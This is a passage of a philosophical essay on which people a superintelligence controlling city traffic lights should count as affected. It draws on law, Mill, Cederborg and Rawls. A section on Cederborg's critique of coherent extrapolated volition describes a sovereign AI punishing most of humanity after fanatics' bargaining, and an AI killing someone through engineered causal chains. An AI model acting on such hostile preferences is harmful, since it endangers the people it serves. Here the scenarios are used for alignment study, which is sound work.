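Courts often also ask how likely the later act was. In 1970 the House of Lords considered a claim against the British government over young offenders who had escaped from their guards and damaged a yacht. Lord Reid said that a later human act breaks the chain unless it was at least very likely. A superintelligence that was 95 percent sure of the killer's decision would find that the chain held, while city hall would find it broken. Simonds quotes an earlier judgment in which Denning treated foreseeability as vital to deciding both who can sue for an injury and what effect intervening causes have. Under rules like these, an intervening choice excludes fewer people as predictions improve.

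Hart and Honoré's stricter test avoids this expansion. It may be the best way to decide whom to blame, but it is less convincing as a test of who is affected. Ben has at least as strong a reason to object to a timetable that leaves him alone with a murderer as to one that puts him in front of a van. It would be strange to drop him from the affected set because the murderer will be more to blame for his death.

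### Side effects and means

The superintelligence doesn't want Ben to die. The doctrine of double effect, which philosophers usually trace to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of killing in self-defence, treats this as morally important. It permits an act with a bad effect if the act isn't wrong in itself, the agent intends only the good effect, the bad effect isn't her means to the good one, and the good is important enough to justify the bad. In the standard example, one pilot bombs a munitions factory, knowing that the blast will kill people who live nearby. Another kills the same number of people by bombing their homes to break the enemy's morale. Many who accept the doctrine think that the first bombing may be justified but the second is not.

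Ben is like someone who lives near the factory. His death doesn't help anyone get home, and the superintelligence would be glad if the van missed him, so its act meets the conditions about intention. But the act must also meet the last condition, proportionality, and the superintelligence can't check that without counting Ben's death, so it can't use the doctrine to decide whom to leave out.

Better foresight also makes it harder to say what the system intends. Suppose it searches through thousands of timetables for the one with the fewest deaths. In the timetable it chooses, a lorry driver dies in a crash that blocks an icy road. A coach that would have skidded off the road has to stop behind the wreck, and its twenty passengers live. A person who arranged the crash to stop the coach would be using the driver as a means. The system may have compared only the totals and never planned the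 crash as a step, yet it chose that timetable because of the crash's effect. If using people as a means is forbidden, its designers would have to make it examine how each option prevents deaths, as well as how many people die.

The designers could also use the doctrine to set a narrower rule, under which everyone's losses count but only people whom the system sets out to affect get a veto. Ben, the Irish roofer and anyone else whom the lights affect only as a side effect wouldn't get one. Thomas Cederborg, who studies what goals a sovereign AI should have, has proposed a somewhat similar rule, though for reasons unrelated to the traffic example.

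### Decisions about Steve

Cederborg's proposal starts from a flaw in coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea that a sovereign AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly. Since people would still disagree, a 2016 version adds a parliament. Each person has a delegate who represents her perfectly, and the delegates negotiate and vote on what the AI should do. They must negotiate as if a lottery will decide the result, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes, although no lottery takes place. This rule is meant to stop majorities from ignoring minorities. Cederborg (2025) points out in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* that without it, a united 51 percent could have the AI hurt the other 49 percent as much as possible, even if the majority only mildly wanted this.

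The flaw, which Cederborg (2023), in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, was the first to describe in detail, is that the parliament gives extra power to people who want to hurt others. Suppose that 1 percent of people are fanatics who sincerely believe that everyone else is a heretic and deserves the worst punishment an AI could devise. They would settle for a milder punishment if they could be sure of it. With some invented numbers, the bargaining goes like this:

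| | Fanatics' value | Everyone else's value |
|---|---|---|
| The future most people want | 0 | 1 |
| Milder punishment | 20 | −50 |
| Worst punishment | 100 | −10,000 |

1. If there is no deal, the fanatics vote for the worst punishment. Everyone else's delegates must treat this as a 1 percent chance of −10,000, so their expected value is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 10,000, or about −99.
2. A deal in which everyone votes for the milder punishment is worth −50 to them, so they accept it.
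3. The deal is worth 20 to the fanatics, and voting on their own is worth only 0.01 × 100 = 1, so they accept it too.

The AI then punishes 99 percent of humanity with almost unanimous agreement. The "milder" punishment could be horrific, as long as the AI can think of something far worse. Yudkowsky has since added a description of the flaw to his account of the proposal.

Nick Bostrom proposed the parliamentary method for one person who is unsure which moral theory is true. It worked better there because moral theories seldom include the aim of thwarting other theories, whereas among billions of people, some will certainly want others to suffer.

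Cederborg traces the problem to the way the AI adopts preferences about particular people. Billions of people have views about what should happen to one person, whom he calls Steve, and Steve's own vote is too small to matter. Cederborg proposes that the AI take a preference about Steve into account only if it expresses concern for Steve's wellbeing or if Steve would approve of the AI doing so. Everyone gets the same protection. The fanatics' wish to punish Steve meets neither condition, so his delegate need not fear their votes and has no reason to accept a deal.

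In *A necessary Membrane formalism feature*, Cederborg (2024) considers protecting a person, Steve, with a "membrane", a boundary around him that the AI must not cross. Even if the AI can't change anything Steve does or experiences, it could hurt him by secretly creating and torturing minds that he cares about. Designers could close that gap, but an AI that wanted to hurt Steve would find others that no human could think of. Cederborg concludes that the protection has to stop the AI from wanting to hurt him.

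Ripple effects make this argument stronger. An AI that wanted Ben dead could hold one car at a red light forty minutes beforehand, knowing that the actions of innocent people would then lead to his death. A rule that dismissed long causal chains would leave the AI free to kill him this way, whereas Cederborg's rule would remove its motive for doing so.

The rule also keeps the protected group small. When the city's residents ask for a faster timetable, their wish is only about their own journeys, so neither the Irish roofer nor the man in Osaka can block it, however well the superintelligence can trace the effects on them.

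But it isn't about Ben either. Nobody's wish about Ben sends the van to the junction. His own wish to live counts, and so does his mother's wish for him to live, because it expresses concern for him. The AI adds both to everyone else's preferences, including a million small wishes to get home sooner. Whether they outweigh the others depends on how it adds preferences up. The rule gives Ben control over hostility towards him, but not over the indifference that kills him.

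Cederborg calls this kind of influence necessary but not sufficient. In the 2024 post, the AI has no wish to hurt Steve but treats a historical monument in a way he finds unacceptable. A rule that protected everything Steve cares about would contradict itself as soon as someone else cared just as much about the same monument. Giving each person a say over the preferences the AI adopts about her avoids this contradiction, because everyone can have that say at the same time. But it doesn't guarantee anyone a good outcome. Cederborg also holds that any choice a powerful AI makes, including doing nothing, will make things worse for someone.

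The rule also needs a clearer definition of "about". A delegate who hates Ben and has seen the forecast could vote for A and say that she likes the new timetable. To apply the rule, the AI would have to look into why she prefers A. The exception for wellbeing could also let people interfere in someone else's life. Cederborg imagines a man called Dave who cracks his knuckles and likes being a person who does so. Everyone else wants the AI to change him. An AI that gave Dave meaningful influence over preferences about himself would leave him alone. But if the others believe that knuckle-cracking is bad for his joints, they are expressing concern for his wellbeing, and the rule as Cederborg first wrote it would let the AI take their wish into account without Dave's approval. He offered the rule as one example from a large family, and a version that always required Dave's approval would avoid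 this problem.

### When tracing improves

Courts have had to decide what to do when scientists trace harm along a route that nobody could follow before. For example, greenhouse gases from a power station mix with those from other sources, warm the whole planet and affect everyone on it to some degree.

In *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz v Switzerland* (2024), an association of older Swiss women and four of its members complained to the European Court of Human Rights that Switzerland was doing too little about climate change. Heatwaves are particularly dangerous for older women. The court hears complaints from individuals only if they are victims of a violation, and it saw that almost anyone might claim to be a victim of climate change, so it set two conditions. The person must be intensely exposed to the harm, with significant consequences for her, and there must be a pressing need to protect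 her individually because the state's measures are absent or inadequate. The court called this threshold especially high and found that none of the four women met it.

The court then allowed the association to bring the case without showing that any of its members would qualify as a victim, and it ruled that Switzerland had violated the right to respect for private and family life. So people who did not qualify as individual victims were still heard through an organisation that represented them.

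In the other case, Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a Peruvian farmer and mountain guide, sued the German energy company RWE. His house is in Huaraz, below a glacial lake that has grown as the ice has melted. He wanted RWE to pay part of the cost of protecting the town, in proportion to its share of the world's industrial emissions, which he later put at 0.38 percent. In 2016 a court in Essen dismissed the claim, partly because, with so many emitters, it couldn't see a direct causal chain from RWE's emissions to the lake.

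The Higher Regional Court in Hamm also dismissed it, in May 2025, but for a different reason. It said that a large emitter could in principle have to pay its share of such costs, and that the distance between Germany and Peru was no reason to reject the claim. Lliuya lost because the court found only about a 1 percent chance of a flood reaching his house in the next thirty years, and found that any water that did arrive would be too shallow and slow to damage the structure.

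The court measured the whole danger to the house, not just the part that RWE had added. If the risk were divided in proportion to emissions, RWE's part would be 0.38 percent of 1 percent, or about 1 in 26,000. If the court had compared each emitter's part with its threshold, no emitter could ever have been liable, even if the flood had been certain. A superintelligence that examined its traffic lights one at a time could overlook people in the same way, if many lights each added a little to the danger those people faced.

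Climate change differs from the ripples in that every tonne of carbon dioxide pushes the world's temperature in the same direction, so scientists can estimate how much an emitter adds to a risk without following any particular molecule. A tonne also changes which days are stormy and who is out in the rain, as Ana's car does, but neither court case relied on those effects. Both courts accepted that harm can travel a long, diffuse route through the acts of millions of people. They turned individuals away because those individuals could show too little danger to their health or homes.

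## Is a person affected only when her interests are touched?

Both climate courts asked what the harm threatened and how badly. Philosophers have argued about a similar test since 1859, when John Stuart Mill published *On Liberty*. Mill held that society may use force or punishment against a competent adult only to prevent harm to others, and must leave her to decide whatever concerns only herself.

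An old objection is that no act concerns only the person who does it. Gray (1979), in *Mill*, quotes the judge James Fitzjames Stephen, who said that separating acts that concern oneself from acts that concern others is like separating acts that happen in time from acts that happen in space. Every act happens in both. Ripple effects make it almost literally true that every act also concerns others. Saunders, in *Reformulating Mill's Harm Principle*, gives yawning as an example of an act so trivial that it may touch nobody's interests, even the yawner's. But a yawn that keeps Ana on her doorstep for a second also puts her a second behind on the road, which could affect other people there.

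In *Mill on Self-Regarding Actions* (1968), the philosopher C. L. Ten noted that this objection seemed to have completely discredited the idea of an act that concerns only the agent. His later chapter *The Traditional Interpretation*, on The Victorian Web, describes an early defence of the idea by Mill's disciple John Morley, who proposed leaving out an act's remote effects. That doesn't help with people who loathe what their neighbours do, since the loathing affects them at once. Nor does it help with ripple effects, because it would leave out Ben's death.

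Mill accepted that someone who ruins her own life may seriously affect those close to her and, to a lesser degree, everyone else.

### Effects and interests

J. C. Rees gave the best-known reply to the objection in a 1960 paper, *A Re-Reading of Mill on Liberty*. He pointed out that in crucial passages Mill writes about harming people's interests, and argued that affecting someone differs from affecting her interests. Whether an act affects her is a matter of fact, and it may do so only because she is unusually sensitive, but whether it affects her interests depends partly on standards about what is important. The man in Osaka whose tea cools in a different draught is affected, but by any sensible standard he has no interest in the draught.

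Rees thought that interests "depend for their existence on social recognition". Richard Wollheim objected that this makes Mill's principle conservative and lets its content vary from one society to another. In a town that thinks women shouldn't run businesses, a ripple effect that closes Clara's shop would touch no recognised interest. Gray adds that a committed puritan might claim an interest in the moral environment around his children. If enough of his neighbours agreed, he would have that interest by Rees's standard, and it would count against the people Mill wanted to protect.

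Ted Honderich proposed replacing society's standards with the principle of utility, so that people's interests are whatever they ought to be if happiness is the goal. Ten replies that the liberty principle then has no independent role, because nobody can state it without appealing to utility. A superintelligence would face a practical version of this problem, since it would have to work out which interests best promote everyone's happiness before it could tell whom a decision affects and ask them about it.

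Ten offers another standard in The Victorian Web's *Harm as the Non-Fulfilment of Desire*, a chapter of the same book. He thinks that, apart from bodily injury, most of Mill's examples of harm involve breaking the kinds of rules any society needs to survive, such as rules against theft and broken promises. This standard works quite well for judging what people do to each other, but badly for ripples, which usually reach people without anyone breaking a rule. If the new timetable sends Clara's customers elsewhere and she loses her shop, nobody has stolen from her or lied to her.

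Gray bases his own answer on Mill's phrase "the permanent interests of a man as a progressive being". He takes these interests to be security, which includes a person's body and property, and the freedom to choose how to live. This seems the most useful standard for a system that serves people who disagree about nearly everything, since almost any way of life depends on both. It covers Ben's life and probably Clara's shop. It may leave out things that people care about just as much, such as whether a friendship lasts. That is one reason to consider plans and expectations as separate tests.

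### Harm without a private sphere

Saunders thinks that Mill didn't need a category of acts that concern only the agent. Mill also protected acts that affect others with their "free, voluntary, and undeceived consent", and he would let a passer-by briefly hold back someone about to step onto an unsafe bridge, to warn him. Consent explains both views, because a couple accept the risks of their relationship, while the man at the bridge hasn't accepted a risk he doesn't know about. So Saunders suggests that Mill should have allowed interference only to prevent harm that the person harmed doesn't consent to, whether she does it to herself or someone else does it to her. This answers Stephen's objection, because an act can then affect others and still be protected.

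However, this excludes few of the people whom ripple effects reach. Nobody asked Ben whether he would risk his life for a new timetable. Over a long enough time, Ana's walk to the shops probably also harms somebody who hasn't consented to it.

The fact that an act harms someone needn't mean that anyone may stop it. In *J. S. Mill on Harm Prevention*, Saunders argues that Mill treated harm as necessary but not sufficient to justify interference. A shopkeeper who loses customers to a better shop is harmed, but society leaves the better shop alone because competition benefits people in general.

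The same paper discusses whether society may interfere only with people who cause harm, or with anyone if doing so would prevent harm. Saunders argues against limiting interference to the immediate causes of harm. Foresight makes this question much more pressing. If a superintelligence knows that Ben will die because Ana leaves home at half past five, it has a reason to delay her, though she has done nothing wrong. Holding her at a red light for nine seconds seems fine, but keeping her indoors every evening does not. A ban on interfering with harmless acts can no longer protect her, because hardly any act is harmless. Her own interest in liberty protects her instead, and it has to be strong enough to outweigh many small reasons to interfere.

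### Three ripples

Joel Feinberg developed the modern version of Mill's idea in *Harm to Others* (1984). He defined a harm as a setback to an interest, but in asking what the criminal law should forbid, he counted only setbacks that also wrong the person. Saunders also separates harm from wrongdoing, since animals and natural disasters can harm people without wronging them. The setback is what matters for deciding who is affected, so Ben counts as affected because he loses his life, even if nobody wronged him.

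The counterfactual comparative account is a way to identify setbacks. As Klocksiem (2022) defines it, an event harms someone if and only if she is worse off as a result than she would otherwise have been. If w(A) is how well her life goes under timetable A and w(B) is how well it goes under B, then A harms her, compared with B, when

w(A) < w(B)

and the size of the harm is w(B) − w(A). Consider what this implies for three people whose lives the timetable changes.

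The man in Osaka sits next to a different stranger on the bus. They ignore each other and get off at their usual stops, so his life goes equally well either way and he doesn't count as affected under the test. But if he would have married the stranger he no longer meets, he has a great deal at stake, and he counts as soon as the superintelligence can foresee the marriage.

The Irish roofer has a slightly worse week. Rain costs him half a day's pay, he comes home soaked and he snaps at his son. This setback is real but ordinary. Counting setbacks like it would put nearly everybody in the affected set, so the test needs a threshold.

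Ben dies in a crash, so the harm to him passes any reasonable threshold. The forty minutes and the number of people between the light and the crash make no difference. If the timetable would kill a woman in Peru in eleven years, and the superintelligence somehow foresaw it, she would count as much as Ben does. So the test excludes trivial effects but doesn't limit who counts as affected to people near the act.

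When the system has only probabilities, it can multiply each possible loss by its chance. Suppose that Ben, if he survives, has 40 good years ahead of him, or 2,080 weeks. With a 1 in 200 risk of a fatal crash under A and a 1 in 10,000 risk under B, his expected loss from A is

(0.005 − 0.0001) × 2,080 ≈ 10 weeks

If the roofer's bad week is a fifth worse than it would have been, he loses 0.2 weeks. A threshold of four weeks would include Ben and exclude the roofer.

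But expected losses don't always show what is at stake. If A gives someone an even chance of gaining or losing ten years of life, her expected loss is zero, yet she would hardly agree that the choice doesn't affect her. To account for this, the superintelligence could check her possible gains and losses separately.

### Worse off than what?

These examples compare A with B because the city already uses B. Other baselines are possible, and whom A harms depends on which one is used. The table gives invented scores out of 10 for how well three lives go over a year.

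| | Expected before the choice | Under A | Under B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 6 | 7 | 9 |
| Clara | 7 | 6 | 4 |
| Ana | 3 | 4 | 3 |

If doing nothing means leaving B in place, then A harms only Ben, who gets 7 instead of 9. If the baseline is what people could expect before the choice, A harms only Clara, who drops from 7 to 6. If the baseline is a fixed standard of 5, below which a life counts as going badly, A harms only Ana, even though it leaves her better off than she was before or would be under B.

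Immerman argues in *Harm, baselines, and the worse than nothing account* that you harm someone if you leave her worse off than if you had done nothing to her. In *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem*, he presents a closely related version as a solution to a serious difficulty with the counterfactual account. Suppose that if the superintelligence hadn't chosen A, it would have chosen another timetable that also kills Ben. Ben is then no worse off than he would otherwise have been, so the counterfactual account seems to imply that A doesn't harm him. But he is much worse off than if the system had done nothing, so A does harm him on Immerman's account.

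Ripple effects cause several problems for using inaction as the baseline. A system that changes anything probably does something to everyone, so it can do nothing to Ben only by doing nothing. If doing nothing means keeping timetable B, then B harms nobody by definition, although it kills 50 people. Timetable C kills only 40, but if those 40 would have survived under B, C harms every one of them. A rule against seriously harming anyone compared with inaction would therefore forbid C, along with nearly every other improvement. It is also unclear whether inaction, for a system that already runs the lights, means leaving them on the old timetable or switching them off.

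Comparing people with their earlier prospects avoids favouring B. City hall gave every resident a 1 in 20,000 risk, so the 50 people who die under A and the 50 who die under B all do far worse than they could have expected. In *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, Unruh (2022) defends a similar view, that being worse off than before is a harm, and says philosophers seldom take it seriously. But people can suffer harm without becoming worse off. Tahzib, in *What is the explanatory role of the harm principle*, quotes Joseph Raz's point that you can harm someone by denying him what is due to him. Ana scores 3 both before the choice and under B, so on this baseline B does not harm her, even if the city owes her a bus service that would make her life much better.

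Earlier prospects also depend on who is estimating them. If the superintelligence forecasts what will happen under B before it considers any change, Ben's earlier prospect is his life under B. The baseline becomes the same as inaction, and B again harms nobody.

With a fixed standard, the superintelligence can check whether Ana's life is going badly without knowing how it would have gone under another timetable, which would be useful beyond the prediction horizon. But the standard would also count as affected a farmer in Peru who is equally poor under both timetables, and it would ignore Ben's drop from 9 to 7.

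The comparison gets harder when there are many options. Klocksiem discusses a case in which Batman doesn't give Robin a set of golf clubs. Robin is worse off than if he had received them, but Batman hasn't harmed him. A superintelligence that could compare millions of timetables might find one for each resident in which she meets the right people, avoids every accident and gets home early. She would be worse off under almost any other timetable. If that counted as harm, the superintelligence would harm nearly everyone whichever timetable it chose.

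The superintelligence can, however, decide who is affected without choosing a baseline, by checking whether each person's life would go substantially better or worse under A than under B. The difference is 2 points for Ben, 2 for Clara and 1 for Ana, whichever timetable comes first. The superintelligence needs a baseline only to decide who can complain of harm. The set of options still matters, because adding options can increase the largest difference between any two of them but never reduce it. It should therefore compare only timetables it might seriously choose.

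### Small harms that add up

A threshold excludes the roofer's bad week, but it could also excuse serious harm done in small steps. Derek Parfit's "harmless torturers" are the best-known example. In the version Kagan discusses in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), a thousand people each control one switch on a machine that sends an electric current through a victim. Turning on one more switch never increases the current enough for him to notice, but when all thousand are on, he is in agony. Each torturer can claim that his own switch makes no difference.

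Kagan argues that the case as described is impossible. Suppose someone asks the victim after each switch whether he is in pain. He answers no when no switches are on and yes when all thousand are. His answer must change at some point, so at least one switch makes a difference he can feel. Julia Nefsky objects that this merely dismisses the puzzle of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, though removing them all does.

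Hedden argues in *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, without needing to solve the puzzle, that at least one step must change how much pain the victim is in. If every step left him in exactly as much pain as the one before, the last would be exactly as painful as the first, and it isn't. He may be unable to tell which step made the difference, because people can't always distinguish two very similar pains. This argument is more convincing than Kagan's, and it suggests that a loss can be real even when the person can't detect it. So a threshold can't be justified by assuming that everything below it is harmless.

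Kagan's better-known argument concerns acts that usually make no difference but occasionally make a large one. Suppose that a butcher orders 25 more chickens each time he has sold 25. A shopper who doesn't know how many he has sold has a 1 in 25 chance of causing an order for 25 chickens. On average, her purchase leads to

1/25 × 25 = 1

more chicken being raised and killed. She therefore has a reason not to buy it, although her purchase probably changes nothing.

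The argument relies on the buyer's ignorance. Kagan imagines that well-informed callers tell her that exactly 66 other people will buy chickens that day. Her purchase would make 67, and the butcher will order two crates either way, so she can buy the chicken without causing any extra suffering. Hedden points out that the more someone knows about where such tipping points lie, the smaller her expected effect usually becomes, except in the rare case where she turns out to be right at one.

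A superintelligence might often be as well informed as Kagan's shopper. Suppose it sends 67 lorries past Clara's bedroom in a month, and she loses a night's sleep for every 25 that pass. If it considers the lorries one at a time, it finds that she would still have lost two nights without any particular one, so no single lorry harms her, even though together they do. Each of 67 shoppers could at least reply that she controlled only her own purchase. The superintelligence controls all 67 lorries, so it should compare sending them with sending none. The threshold should apply to the whole policy, for the same reason that a court shouldn't dismiss each emitter's share of a flood separately.

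Whether ripples would also add up until everyone passes the threshold depends on whether the small effects push in the same direction. If 10,000 decisions each take one minute from Clara, she loses 10,000 minutes, or nearly seven days. If each decision instead gives her a minute or takes one away, independently and with equal probability, her typical net gain or loss is only about √10,000 = 100 minutes. We have no reason to expect most ripples to keep pushing the same person in the same direction, so a threshold can ignore trivial ones fairly safely, unless they come from a policy that keeps taking a little from the same person.

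Small losses can also add up across many people. If a decision takes one minute from every person on Earth, nobody passes a threshold of four weeks, but together they lose about 15,000 years. So the system still needs the totals, as it did when choosing between B and C. Under any fixed threshold, a loss of 3.9 weeks also counts very differently from a loss of 4.1 weeks. Weighting votes by stake could avoid this problem.

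### Distaste for other people's lives

Mill discusses a country whose Muslim majority bans pork, and he accepts that their disgust is sincere. Suppose Ana eats pork at home and her neighbour finds the thought revolting. On the counterfactual account, the neighbour is worse off than if Ana ate lamb, and if he broods about it enough, he could pass the threshold. A superintelligence that could detect such feelings in eight billion people might find that almost any private act upsets somebody.

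Ten explains that for R. M. Hare (not the Hare who wrote about statistical people), harming someone means frustrating her desires. By that definition, an innocent Jew going about his daily life harms a fanatical Nazi who wants him dead. Hare accepted that if fanatics' desire to be rid of Jews outweighed the Jews' desire to live, people ought to comply with it, but he was confident that no such case would arise. Designers of a sovereign AI couldn't rely on that confidence, because Cederborg's fanatics need only 1 percent of the votes to get most of what they want.

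Mill held that disapproval isn't a harm, so there is nothing to weigh against Ana's freedom. Saunders reports a similar argument by Jeremy Waldron that, on Mill's view, people have no interest in avoiding the distress of having their deepest convictions challenged. This is plausible when someone hears a good argument against her religion, but less plausible for the neighbour, who gains nothing from his disgust and would be happier without it.

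Wollheim tried to justify the exclusion on utilitarian grounds. If distress about an act's wrongness could count against it, enough people could make any act wrong by believing strongly that it was. He therefore thought that utilitarians should calculate as though nobody had formed a moral opinion yet. But Ten argues that most people who feel this distress aren't utilitarians, and that their distress exists whether or not a utilitarian agrees with them. Wollheim's proposal would also, oddly, ignore the neighbour's disgust if he had a carefully reasoned religious objection to pork, but count it if the smell made him feel sick.

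Ronald Dworkin proposed that governments ignore all "external preferences", meaning preferences about what other people should do or have. He argued that including them is a kind of double counting, because a swimmer who wants a pool benefits from her own preference and again from that of a non-swimmer who approves of swimming. But Ten points out that two people have two preferences, and each counts once. He also describes parents who would rather have a theatre for themselves but want a pool much more for their children's sake. Ignoring their wish seems unfair, which suggests that some external preferences are objectionable because of their content.

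Dworkin's stronger argument is that nobody should lose her freedom because others think less of her. Mill makes a related point by comparing the bigot to a thief. The thief may want the purse as much as its owner does, but wanting it gives him no claim to it. Mill also asks members of a majority to imagine being in the minority, where they would think it unjust for others to ban their religion out of disgust.

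These arguments show that the neighbour's distress gives him no authority over Ana's dinner. That seems the right justification, because nobody could have much of a private life if everyone else's disgust limited it. A rule that gave people influence in proportion to their disgust would also reward them for becoming more disgusted. But the arguments don't show that the distress is unreal or unimportant, and Ten concludes that Mill's exclusion goes further than utilitarianism can support.

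However, the exclusion should be narrow. Ten imagines strict Sabbatarians, Christians who believe that Sunday is for worship, who become physically ill at the thought of Sunday entertainment. As Ten notes, the entertainment is part of the cause, even if some would blame the Sabbatarians' extreme sensitivity instead, and the illness damages their health by any standard. A superintelligence could treat the illness as a reason to help them, perhaps by finding them a route to church that avoids the theatres, without giving them a say in whether the theatres open.

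## Do plans and expectations draw a better line?

Nora is about to open a bakery in the city. Under timetable B it does well, and her life scores 7 out of 10. Under A, a ripple effect gives her a lung infection that leaves her unable to work with flour. She closes the shop, retrains as a teacher and comes to enjoy it, and her life again scores 7. If the superintelligence compares only how well her life goes, it finds no difference between A and B and leaves her out of the affected set, even though A ends the baking career she wanted.

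A test based on plans would include her. It might also exclude trivial effects well, because most plans survive even when many details of a life change.

### Living by a plan

Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, follows the philosopher Josiah Royce in describing a person as a human life lived according to a plan. On his account, someone is happy when she is successfully carrying out a rational plan. Such a plan has general aims at the top and more specific plans beneath them, which she fills in when the time comes. Nora may decide at 25 that she wants her own business and at 30 that it will be a bakery, and leave the choice of flour until the week before she opens. If a ripple effect changes which flour she uses, her plan to open a bakery of her own stays the same.

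Rawls calls a person's plan rational if they would choose it after careful thought, with full knowledge of the relevant facts. Requiring full knowledge would cause trouble here, because a superintelligence that foresaw the infection could conclude that, under A, Nora's rational plan had always been to teach, and that nothing had gone wrong with that plan. So the test has to protect the plans people actually have.

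The political philosopher Robert Goodin explains why a disrupted plan calls for redress. His 1989 essay "Theories of Compensation", reprinted in *Utilitarianism as a public philosophy*, distinguishes two ways to compensate for a loss. One gives people new means to the ends they already had, such as a sighted assistant for a man who has gone blind. The other gives them different satisfactions, such as a Mediterranean cruise after a bereavement. Economists tend to treat the two as equivalent if they leave a person equally well off. Goodin objects that the second kind leaves her "differently off". It pushes her out of her own projects and into others without letting her decide, and it makes her life less coherent. He compares this to somebody selling your house without asking and then telling you he got an exceptionally good price.

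The parts of a plan also depend on each other. Nora has spent a year learning to bake, borrowed money and signed a lease, and much of that goes to waste if the shop closes. Goodin adds that if people couldn't rely on the later steps of a plan, they might never risk the earlier ones.

### The bakery under two timetables

Let p(A) be the probability that a person's plan succeeds under A, given what the decision-maker knows, and let p(B) be the same for B. The plan test counts her as affected if

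|p(A) − p(B)| > threshold

The left side is her D when her life is described with only two entries, "plan succeeds" and "plan fails". Suppose Nora plans to keep her bakery open for at least five years and, as far as city hall knows, her chance of doing so is 60 percent under either timetable. Suppose also that the threshold is 1 percent.

Most ripple effects make no difference to her. She buys her flour from a different mill, because she got talking to a different salesman at a trade fair. A delivery that would have come on Monday comes on Tuesday. Her customers change too. If 2,000 people pass the shop each day and each independently has a 10 percent chance of coming in, she gets about 60,000 customers in a year of 300 working days. Even if an entirely different crowd passed under A, the two yearly totals would typically differ by only about

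√(2 × 300 × 2,000 × 0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 330

which is about half a percent. If she needs 50,000 customers to cover her costs, replacing every one of them with a stranger wouldn't endanger the shop. (Real customers are less independent than this, since a wet day keeps many of them at home at once, so the real difference would be larger.)

Then, one evening in her second winter, a man with the lung infection catches an earlier bus under A and reaches her counter just before she closes. The superintelligence sees this coming a few minutes ahead. It puts her chance of catching the infection at 30 percent and the chance that it would then end her career at 10 percent. Her chance of success under A falls to

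0.60 × (1 − 0.3 × 0.1) = 0.582

The difference is 0.018, so she now counts as affected. The early bus is the same kind of ripple effect as the late delivery and differs only in its result for the bakery.

### How much detail belongs in a plan?

Nora could describe her plans in many ways. The table gives invented figures for how much her chance of success differs between A and B under four descriptions. The last column assumes that the superintelligence knows she will fall ill under A and have to close.

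| Nora's plan | Difference from ordinary ripples | Difference from the illness |
|---|---|---|
| Earn a decent living | 0 | 0 |
| Run a bakery for five years | 0 | 0.60 |
| Sell the first loaf to her mother | 0.20 | 0 |
| Win a national baking prize | 0 | 0.005 |

If her plan is to earn a decent living, even the illness doesn't affect her, because she can do that as a teacher. If her plan is to sell the first loaf to her mother, a ripple that delays her mother's bus does affect her. A superintelligence could therefore count few people as affected by describing everyone's plans in general terms, or count most of the city by describing them in detail.

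If being affected brings a vote, letting people describe their own plans gives Nora a reason to say that hers always included a particular mill and a particular morning. Rawls's layers don't settle which description to use either, because "earn a decent living" is a layer above "run a bakery", and a rule that protected only the top layer would leave the bakery out.

Goodin's distinction helps more. A different mill is a new means to the same end, whereas teaching is a different end, so only the loss of the bakery would displace Nora's plan. But this depends on how we describe the end. Goodin says that a traveller may be indifferent between two roads because both lead to the same town, or between the roads to Glasgow and Edinburgh because the two cities are equally amusing. He treats the second case as a choice between different goals, but a traveller who only wanted an amusing evening might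 say she had one goal and two ways to reach it.

It might work to ask people in advance which substitutes they would accept without feeling they had given something up. Nora would presumably accept another mill and refuse another career. The system would have to ask before anyone knew what depended on the answers, and eight billion people would have to know fairly well what they would accept.

### Expecting something and being entitled to it

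Some people have no plan they could write down, but nearly everyone has expectations. Bentham, in *Principles of the Civil Code*, calls expectation a chain that joins our present existence to our future one. It lets people form a general plan of conduct, and it makes the separate moments of a life "parts of a continuous whole". When something breaks the chain, he argues, people suffer the pain of disappointed expectation, a distinct evil on top of whatever they lose. He wanted the law to prevent that pain by upholding the expectations it had created, above all about property.

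This would exclude nearly all ripple effects, however far ahead the superintelligence could see. The man in Osaka expected his tea to cool but had no view about the draught. The Irish roofer expected some wet days this month without knowing which. Hardly anyone can foresee the particular course of events that B would bring, so hardly anyone expects it or would be disappointed if A were chosen and it didn't happen.

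There are exceptions. Suppose the roofer reads a forecast of a dry Thursday and promises to mend a neighbour's roof that day, but a ripple effect brings the rain forward. He expected something definite and is disappointed, but it doesn't follow that anyone owed him good weather.

Brown's *A Theory of Legitimate Expectations*, a 2017 article about government agencies, distinguishes two kinds of expectation. A predictive expectation is a belief about what will happen, such as that a storm will hit your town. A prescriptive expectation is a belief about what somebody should do, such as that the government should open its storm shelters. A legitimate expectation includes both, and the person who holds it must have good grounds for it. The roofer had only a predictive expectation. If the council had told Nora that the bus stop outside her shop would stay for five years, she would have had a legitimate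 expectation that the council would keep it there.

Philosophers disagree about what gives an expectation good grounds. Brown first discusses an account he finds in Bentham, on which an expectation is legitimate if the law supports it. But custom can support expectations too, as when people build homes on disused land because, by custom, nobody is evicted from it.

On another account, expectations are legitimate only if the surrounding institutions are just. Allen Buchanan attributes this account to Rawls, for whom just institutions do as much as possible for the worst off. Buchanan argues that whenever someone discovers a way to do more, the existing institutions become unjust and every expectation that rests on them loses its legitimacy. Brown doubts that this is Rawls's view, since Rawls wrote about legitimate expectations in a fully just society. If the account were right, a superintelligence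 that kept finding better ways to help the poor would make people's legitimate expectations illegitimate almost as soon as they formed them.

Lukas Meyer and Pranay Sanklecha, whose work Brown also discusses, ask whether the authority is legitimate instead of whether the institutions are perfectly just. On their view, a legitimate government that limits carbon emissions doesn't frustrate any legitimate expectation, even though many people expected to keep emitting as before. This test gives strange results for a sovereign AI. If the AI had legitimate authority, people couldn't legitimately complain when its lawful changes disappointed their expectations. If it had none, expectations based on its promises wouldn't be legitimate, so it would owe Nora less because it had no right to rule her.

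In his own account, Brown avoids that result by asking who created the expectation. An agency is responsible if it took on the job of deciding a matter and then led someone to expect a certain decision, through a promise, carelessness or, in some cases, just its past conduct. In one of his examples, a woman in Trafford, England, received public money to pay for a man's care. She emailed the council to ask whether she could employ her son, who lived in the same household, got no clear answer, and employed him. Council policy normally ruled this out, but the council took no action for about a year after it found out, then gave her four weeks' notice that it would stop paying. The ombudsman decided that mother and son had a legitimate expectation because the council had failed to warn them.

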